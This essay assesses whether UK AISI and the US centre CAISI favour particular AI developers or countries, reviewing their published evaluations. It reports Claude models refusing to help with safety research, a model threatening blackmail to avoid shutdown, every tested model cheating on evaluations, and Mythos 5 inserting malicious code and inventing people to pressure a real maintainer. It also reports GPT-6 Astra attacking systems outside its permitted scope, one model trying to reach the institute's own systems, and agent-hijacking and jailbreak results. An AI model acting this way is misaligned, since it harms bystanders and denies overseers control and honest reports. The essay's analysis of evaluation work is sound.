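Almost all of this criticism is aimed at Anthropic. Marcus, Newport and Khlaaf object to the company's evidence, or to its refusal to let others check it, and their objections are a reason for more outside testing. Marcus called for government oversight. Newport urged readers to discount nearly everything AI companies claim until someone can verify it independently, but he did not mention UK AISI's attempt at this.

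The closest published charge is against a different official body, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The security blog flyingpenguin, which had already called Anthropic's evidence "ALL marketing" in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, accused them in June of laundering a vendor's marketing. *The National Academies Launders Mythos* objects that they printed the 83.1% benchmark score as an established fact when it was Anthropic's own figure. That criticism doesn't apply well to UK AISI, which ran the model itself on tests that Anthropic had not designed.

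The charge against the institute appears mainly in comment threads. Some readers dismissed its charts as hype, and others complained that it had published no confidence intervals. But people in the same discussions suggested that Anthropic had given the institute access hoping for good publicity and had ended up looking bad. The complaint about confidence intervals is fair, but the claim that the institute was working on Anthropic's behalf fits poorly with what it published.

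UK AISI stated the limits of its test in the same post as the results, and showed Mythos Preview on the same charts as its rivals, where its lead on single tasks was modest. There was also a practical reason to publish promptly, because the post advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and that advice would have been less useful months later. The publication date alone doesn't show whether the institute meant to help defenders or attract headlines.

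The GPT-5.5 test is better evidence, because it was awkward for Anthropic. Seventeen days after the Mythos Preview result, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, and it attributed such skills to general progress in reasoning, coding and autonomy. This undercut any impression that Anthropic's model was unique. The test was also partly unflattering to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the institute's staff needed six hours to develop a technique that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

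UK AISI also published unfavourable results about Anthropic's models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* finds "a troubling pattern" in UK AISI's separate tests of whether Mythos Preview would sabotage work. UK AISI later published adverse findings on the model's successor, Mythos 5.

### How the press used the result

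Journalists used the Mythos Preview test both to support Anthropic's announcement and to play it down, sometimes in the same article. HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, credits the institute with adding "some independent public verification" to Anthropic's reports, but notes that Mythos Preview was not significantly different from other recent models on individual tasks.

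Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site DIGIT, was more sceptical. He wrote that the question was still open, that the model's performance fell short of the doomsday scenario Anthropic had implied, and that the institute's findings were perhaps "a useful reality check". He based this partly on the model's "only" 3 completions in 10 attempts. *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, in the trade publication UC Today, similarly found "a more nuanced picture than the hype might imply".

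*That Mythos moment*, from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, took the evaluation as support for "a middle position between hype and dismissal" and told clients that the real change was speed. After the stronger results in May, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* still placed the truth somewhere between marketing hype and a major shift. If UK AISI had set out to promote Mythos Preview, it had only modest success. The coverage treated the model as a serious advance, but it also gave the institute's doubts more prominence than Anthropic's own announcement had.

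None of this measures how much Anthropic gained from the test. The company had attracted enormous attention before 13 April, including a New York Times column in which Thomas Friedman called its decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign". Most people could not buy Mythos Preview that spring, so any benefit would have come through Anthropic's reputation, investors or other products. Nobody has published figures that separate the effect of the institute's test from that of the rest of the launch.

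The institute's test of GPT-5.5 had a more direct commercial use, and it helped OpenAI. The Decoder suggested that, given the results, Anthropic "could have skipped that extra layer of caution", and asked whether the company had restricted Mythos Preview because it lacked computing power. In June, CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* said that banks without access to Mythos Preview "may be reassured" by the institute's analysis if they could get GPT-5.5 Cyber. OpenAI had reportedly offered that version to nine large British banks. The article came close to giving buying advice based on a government test. But the institute had tested the ordinary GPT-5.5 in April, not the Cyber version, and by June it had already published better results for the newer version of Mythos Preview.

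## Does the UK institute's full record of publications favour any developer?

Most of the results that UK AISI publishes are about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but they have been unfavourable to the two companies about as often as favourable. Since November 2024 the institute has published at least 14 sets of findings about named models. Eight cover Anthropic's models and seven cover OpenAI's, with three covering both. The remaining two cover Chinese open-weight models. None covers a test of a model from Google, Meta or xAI, and that absence is harder to explain than anything the institute has written about Anthropic and OpenAI.

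### The record

UK AISI's blog index, which runs to 26 October 2026, lists each post with a one-line summary. For nine posts, the title or summary names a model that the institute tested. Four others name the models only in their text. The institute published one more test on 1 December.

The table names a developer only where its model was a subject of the findings, not where it served as a comparison. A finding "helps" if it makes the model look more capable or better behaved than its rivals or predecessors, or than the institute expected. It "hurts" if it makes the model look less capable or shows it breaking rules. "Mixed" means some of each, and "unclear" means the index describes the test but gives no result.

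| Date | Subject | Developer | Joint with that developer? | Main finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | No (with the US institute) | None in the index | Unclear |
| 18 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | No (with the US institute) | None in the index | Unclear |
| 26 Nov 2025 | Three Claude models, tests for misalignment | Anthropic | No | No sabotage, but frequent refusals to help with safety research | Mixed |
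| 13 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, hacking | Anthropic | No | First to complete a simulated network attack | Helps |
| 27 Apr 2026 | Sabotage of safety research | Anthropic | No | Worrying behaviour by Mythos Preview | Hurts |
| 30 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5, hacking | OpenAI | No | Among the strongest models tested | Helps |
| May 2026 | Pace of progress in hacking | Anthropic, OpenAI | No | Both companies' models beat the earlier trend | Helps both |
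| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | Zhipu, DeepSeek | No | Behind the leaders, but by less than before | Mixed |
| 21 July 2026 | Cheating in tests | Anthropic, OpenAI | No | Every model tried to cheat | Hurts both |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, hacking | Moonshot | No (with CAISI) | Behind the leading US models | Hurts |
| Aug 2026 | Incident during a hacking test | Anthropic, OpenAI | No | Agents acted against real people | Hurts both |
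| 28 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, attacks outside a test's limits | OpenAI | No | More such attacks than earlier models | Hurts |
| 23 Oct 2026 | Mythos 5, follow-up to the incident | Anthropic | No (Anthropic published its own analysis) | The model attacked despite evidence that its target was real | Hurts |
| 1 Dec 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, hacking | OpenAI | No | Both broke into the institute's hardest simulated network | Helps |

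Two findings are helpful to Anthropic, four are harmful, one is mixed and one is unclear. For OpenAI, three are helpful, three are harmful and one is unclear. With so few cases, the difference between the two companies means very little.

Some of the coding is debatable. All the findings coded as helpful are about skill at hacking, which a regulator might well count against a company. Coding them as harmful would leave both companies with six bad findings and no good ones. The harmful findings also overlap, because the September test and the October follow-up both grew out of the summer's incidents. The sabotage test of 27 April is the least certain entry, coded as harmful because of the Institute for Security and Technology's interpretation of it.

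Some summaries don't name the developers whose models were studied. A post from February 2026 describes a way to break "the best defended systems", and one from March describes tests of seven language models on simulated networks, but neither summary identifies the models' developers. The index also leaves out some of the institute's research, such as a UK AISI report on how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that report to criticise OpenAI. A fuller count would probably include more unfavourable results for the leading companies, though it might also include the first result that names Google.

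### The unflattering findings

The bad findings about Anthropic and OpenAI all concern their models' behaviour. The earliest came from tests of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. According to a summary by the website Nexairi Mentis, the institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, but found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example because they objected to its direction or to taking part in their own training. The sabotage tests of April 2026 covered only Anthropic's models, so only Anthropic could be praised or criticised for the results.

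UK AISI's July post, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, was broader. It defines cheating as reaching a goal in a way that the task forbids or was never meant to allow, such as searching the internet for the answer. The institute had a language model read the transcripts of its hacking tests and flag possible cases. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and the institute took this as a sign that each company's training methods mattered a good deal.

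The cheating post is also relevant to the institute's favourable findings, because a model that cheats undetected will look more skilled than it is. The institute says its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results. It concedes this may become harder to guarantee.

A few days later, AI agents in a UK AISI test acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Staff had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, the agents took 19 actions against outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst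 case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The split of 17 to 2 exaggerates the difference between the models, because many of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort, so it is fairer to count runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions both came from one of its 35 runs (3%), while Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 (21%). If the two models were equally prone to misbehave, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in fifty. This calculation is still too generous to GPT-5.6 Sol, because it treats the runs as independent, even though one agent had left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and later agents followed them. OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-5.6 Sol had used an access token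 left exposed by another company's agent.

The other five models did nothing of the kind in a combined 44 runs, but the institute's post on the incident does not name them, so their developers got no public credit for a clean result. Counting how often each company is named would not reveal this.

UK AISI gave OpenAI little opportunity to influence the account, since it told the company about the incident on 3 August and the report was public by the next day. The institute also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider giving models internet access. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called the accompanying technical report "admirably thorough", but asked why the institute had been running such a test without better monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident of its own. The institute's candour is slightly less impressive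 than it looks, because silence would have been risky once people on GitHub, the website where the attack took place, had seen and challenged the malicious code.

In the post, UK AISI offered a reassurance that arguably favoured Anthropic, writing that the models were not commercially available in the form it had tested. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited partners without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Those partners may therefore be using a model closer to the tested one than the institute's wording suggests.

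Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argued that models do not necessarily go rogue by themselves, but that testers can easily set them up to attack. The institute's follow-up in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), made it harder to blame the testers. The institute's researchers re-examined the attack on the software project and built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks were. They also gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attack did not fall. The model would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out. When it was wrong about whether its targets were real, it always thought they were simulated.

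Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the company restarted the test from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. All four faced similar conditions, so the institute's set-up cannot fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Kumari calls the October work a joint review, but describes two separate analyses that reached much the same conclusion.

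The institute turned to OpenAI in September. It had built a new, fully simulated test, based on the summer's incidents, to see whether a model given a hard hacking challenge would attack outside software suppliers without permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as permission.

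This was awkward for OpenAI, which had claimed the opposite at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI's result and the institute's could both be right, since ordinary coding puts much less pressure on a model than a very hard hacking challenge with the filters off. The institute also warned, in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), that the model may have recognised that the institute's test was a simulation and behaved worse because of it. But UK AISI still put the comparison between the two models in the summary of its post, which an institute trying to please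 OpenAI would have had good reason not to do.

### Why some developers appear and others do not

UK AISI has published Anthropic's and OpenAI's failures in detail, which it would be unlikely to do if it favoured them. The charge of favouritism fits Google rather better. The index mentions Google DeepMind only as a partner, in a December 2025 post about a new research agreement, and mentions Microsoft in the same role in May 2026. It therefore shows that Google works with the institute, but not how Google's Gemini models behave. Yet The Indian Express lists Google among the companies that disclosed rogue behaviour by their agents in 2026.

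The most obvious of the less sinister explanations is access. UK AISI can test open-weight models without permission, which would explain why Chinese models appear without any sign of a partnership. Giving the institute more access can also expose a developer to more embarrassment. In the cheating study, the institute could not analyse the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to it. It did have access to the raw reasoning of Mythos 5, which supplied some of the most damaging evidence in the October follow-up.

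Access may also explain why the December test covered only OpenAI. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, had reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 in September. However, the institute already had Mythos 5 and could have tested it on the same network, so access is at best part of the explanation. It explains Google's absence even less well, since Google also has a voluntary agreement with the institute.

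The timing of the hacking tests fits well with the institute choosing models for their capability. Its results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra each came out close to a launch that advanced the frontier. Capability could also explain Google's absence if Gemini lagged behind in hacking. But the institute tested Chinese models that it knew were months behind. Capability is also a poor reason to leave a company out of research on cheating, because the institute found no clear relationship between skill and misconduct.

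The remaining possibility is that some companies do not agree to be named. By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 systems, according to UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, but the titles and summaries in its index since November 2024 had named only five. Google's models may well be among the unnamed ones. Companies hand over unreleased models in confidence, so it would be natural for them to have some say over publication. But the institute also leaves names out for reasons that may have nothing to do with consent. It omitted the five well-behaved models from its August post, and in its post on cheating it did not name the model that, in the most striking case, ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems.

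Access and capability together explain most of the attention to Anthropic and OpenAI, so we need not suppose that the institute prefers them. Neither adequately explains Google's absence. Consent seems the most likely reason, but this is a guess. The institute could settle the question by publishing a list of the models it has tested and the terms on which it may name them.

### Does a bad finding still help?

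Frequent mention might benefit a company even when the finding is bad, because it leads readers to think the company's models are worth worrying about. Some coverage supports this. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico opened *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, its account of the September test, by saying that the institute's experts had confirmed the hacking skills OpenAI advertised at launch, though the institute's main concern was that the model ignored its limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. Obsolete complained that OpenAI's disclosure of its earlier incident seemed meant about as much to promote its models' abilities as to inform the public.

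Evidence that a model is skilled at hacking can attract buyers, but a tendency to invent false identities and deceive strangers is a defect, particularly in a product that customers are supposed to leave working unsupervised. A human reviewer stopped Mythos 5 before it succeeded, so the August incident was a poor demonstration of skill. GPT-6 Astra did complete its simulated attacks, which probably made it easier for journalists to treat disobedience as proof of ability.

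The companies did not appear to welcome the attention. OpenAI stressed that the August test did not reflect ordinary use of its models, and attributed the other 17 actions to "another lab". Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Companies would probably say such things even if they welcomed the attention, so this is weak evidence. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI also suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over worries that its safeguards might not be enough. If the institute's findings contributed to that decision, the extra publicity would have to be worth a good deal to make up for the suspension. Nobody has published an estimate of what the mentions were worth to either company.

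The December test is much easier to see as publicity for a developer than any of the bad findings. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and expected it to hold out against every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts. Five hours was the fastest run, and the median was about 15. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and the institute wrote in its post that the models could probably do more than it had shown. This was a strong endorsement of the model's power, and it came two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale.

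UK AISI published detailed caveats. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them: no human defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. Press comparisons were not always as careful. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* described the new models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but the Mythos Preview result it cited came from The Last Ones, an easier network with an attack route built in. The new models are very probably better, given eight months of progress, but the two results came from different tests, and the comparison did not include Anthropic's newer models.

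The institute has also published work that makes alarming results less useful as advertising. In July 2025 its researchers criticised tests of whether models secretly pursue their own aims, and wrote that such results are "often interpreted in exaggerated or unwarranted ways". Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic study in which a model threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Most press coverage failed to emphasise that the researchers had worked hard to provoke the threat. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the institute's criticism as proof that such tests were designed to grab headlines. If the institute had wanted to help Anthropic profit from frightening stories about its models, it would have had little reason to publish this criticism.

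## Do institutes promote their own country's developers?

The case that CAISI, the American centre, favours its own country's developers is stronger than the case that any institute favours a particular company. In September 2025 CAISI published an unfavourable report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the US commerce secretary presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". Most of the report's measurements are sound, and UK AISI has since found a similar gap between Chinese and American models. But CAISI has instructions to publish evaluations of Chinese models, while much of what it learns about American models stays confidential.

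### The DeepSeek report

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed well despite low training costs, and it alarmed the American industry. President Trump's AI Action Plan later directed CAISI to study the leading Chinese models and publish the results. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's press release for the first such report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

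The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model matched V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks at 35% lower cost.

The models differed more on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the frontier American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request so that a model does not refuse it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with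 8% for the American models. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the press release that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The technical report was much more guarded. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its disclaimer that including models does not imply endorsement, "nor does it assert their superiority over any other model". CAISI added that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". Some of this is probably boilerplate, but Lutnick still drew the conclusion that the report had disclaimed. CAISI had also tested one Chinese company's models, which is no basis for his warning about foreign AI in general,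 including French or Canadian models.

Politicians used the report within days. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who hoped the report would win more support from both parties for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The article also quotes a consultant who described Chinese models as "like Huawei on steroids".

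### How the objections fare

The most detailed attack came in October, when Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes open-weight models with few restrictions, so he has a stake in how governments treat them. Some of his objections are good, though most are to the press release rather than the measurements.

Hartford complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open-weight models such as Meta's Llama or France's Mistral. It had in fact included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the headline comparison used whichever American model did best. The choice makes a large difference, as scores that CAISI published that December, in a report on another Chinese model, show:

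| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
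| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model tested, on six. "American AI dominates" was therefore a fair description of GPT-5 but not of American open-weight models. Among American developers, CAISI tested only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed agreements with it in 2024. MeriTalk pointed out that xAI's Grok was missing, although others had found it generating misinformation and hateful language.

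The security results for gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, support CAISI's case. Critics argued that open-weight models are naturally less protected than hosted services, which a company runs on its own computers and can surround with filters. If that explained DeepSeek's results, gpt-oss should have done badly too. The technical report found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model and, unlike them, did not help with most malicious requests under a well-known jailbreak. People defending the report online gave Hartford this reply. He says that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, which could also be true, because a model may resist one technique and yield to another. A single American open-weight model is also weak evidence of how such models usually behave.

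Whether it is fair to compare an open-weight model with a hosted one depends on the purpose. A business choosing between them cares about the whole product, and it could add its own filters to DeepSeek, as Hartford recommends. Someone worried about criminals should compare the bare open-weight model with the hosted service, because criminals can run the open-weight model without filters but cannot remove the hosted service's filters.

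Hartford's strongest complaint about framing is that NIST reported a nearly 1,000% rise in downloads of DeepSeek's models since January 2025 alongside a warning about risks to national security. Hartford objected that a downloaded model, unlike DeepSeek's own app, sends nothing to China. But the press release based the warning on security weaknesses and censorship, not on data reaching China. A model that obeys planted instructions does so on any computer, and an agent running on a company's own server can still hand over the company's passwords. Downloads are therefore relevant to how many people face the risk, though the percentage is less informative than it looks because the count starts in the month DeepSeek released R1.

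Hartford also stressed that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's models. This is correct, but the press release did not allege any.

CAISI's censorship test measured how far American and Chinese models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, but apparently not how far either repeated the American government's. A model trained under Chinese censorship law was bound to do worse on that measure. The finding is useful to someone who wants reliable answers about Chinese politics, but it can't show which country's models are less biased overall.

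The press release's claim that "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" was too broad, because it was based on a comparison with one American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini. Hartford dismissed the finding as a claim about the price per token, the unit of text for which developers charge. But CAISI had compared the cost of reaching a similar level of performance, which is more useful to a buyer.

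The phrase "adversary AI" is Lutnick's, but the same press release lists assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" among CAISI's tasks. A body that officially calls one group of developers adversaries will struggle to look neutral about them, however carefully its staff run the tests.

### What CAISI found next

CAISI's later reports included some findings favorable to Chinese models, which would be unexpected if its purpose were to discredit them. None of the later announcements came with a statement from Lutnick. In December 2025 CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. It repeated the censorship test in four languages and reported that the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Reporting the results by language made the model look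 better to most foreign users.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. To reach this figure, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

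*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has roughly ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

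The size of the lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. CAISI had built two of those three, and two were not public, so outsiders could not repeat two of the tests with the largest gaps. Hartford had objected to secret benchmarks for the same reason in 2025.

Using private tests is defensible, however. Developers may have trained their models on public questions, deliberately or not, and scores near 100% in mathematics leave little room to tell models apart. One of the three revealing benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2, came from an outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, and showed much the same gap as CAISI's own. CAISI said it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public test to check that it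 had set up the model properly. V4 Pro matched American models only two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but DeepSeek also had an interest in the result.

The same report reversed the earlier finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI listed this among its key findings, which a body trying to promote American products would have had reason not to do.

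The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while an independent index showed a steady one. CAISI's text claims only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, not that the gap is widening. That figure gives little reason for suspicion because it is close to the estimate from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

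CAISI was more favourable still to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed ones. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused to help develop working cyber-attacks.

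CAISI made some effort to get the best performance from GLM-5.2. In the mathematics tests, it used instructions from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without them. The safeguards tests treated the models less evenly. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers rather than through Z.ai's service. CAISI disclosed this and warned that testing the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

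### Does the British institute agree?

UK AISI put Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models in July 2026. Set beside CAISI's eight months, this could suggest that the Americans had exaggerated. But UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, whereas CAISI's figure combined five subjects and applied to a different leading model. Matching the estimates by model and skill removes most of the disagreement:

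| Model | Tester | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects combined | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects combined | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |

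(CAISI named the American models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the gaps in months follow from their release dates. UK AISI gave no figure for V4 Pro's network attack, but said that it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier.)

The two institutes used different tests of GLM-5.2's hacking ability and both arrived at a figure of four months. If either institute was biased against DeepSeek, it was not obviously CAISI, because V4 Pro's result on the simulated network falls outside the British institute's own headline range.

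The agreement carries more weight because Britain's interests differ from America's. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to copy any American ban on Chinese models, because a ban would fall hardest on British firms that cannot afford the largest American developers' fees. UK AISI's post is useful to those firms because it reports that, on tasks both models solved reliably, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. The institute also listed the benefits of open-weight models before their dangers, and said its tests probably slightly understated what these models could do. Still, the two institutes work closely together, so a matching result from a country outside that partnership would be stronger evidence.

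Britain has few frontier developers for its institute to promote. The most likely candidate is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. UK AISI has not published a test that names a DeepMind model, so there is no evidence of whether it would favor a local developer.

The two institutes also group the same kind of results differently. UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI draws one line for the United States and another for China, which presents a technical comparison as a national race. Either grouping would have been accurate in UK AISI's post, where every open-weight model was Chinese and every closed one was American.

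*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, reports the two institutes' joint test of Moonshot's model. It groups the American models together, crediting the best results to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them in the text. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI had used for Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the American models to step 28.5. ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

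These gaps are wide, but the evidence had limits, which the institutes disclosed. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's files, and because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American closed models with the companies' outer filters switched off. That is the right way to measure capability, but the public could not buy the versions that outscored Kimi K3.

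The institutes also reported that Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. No model had completed it before that April, and the institutes wrote that success was no longer exclusive to a small set of models. A report meant to promote American companies would have left this out. Joint tests of this kind may become rarer if developers follow the White House's request to withhold models from the British testers.

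### What CAISI has to publish

CAISI's remit favours American developers far more clearly than its measurements do. The current version on NIST's website makes the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government and requires it to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI). It also requires CAISI to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, but sets no equivalent task for American ones. This difference comes from the political leaders who oversee CAISI and may not reflect what its scientists would prefer.

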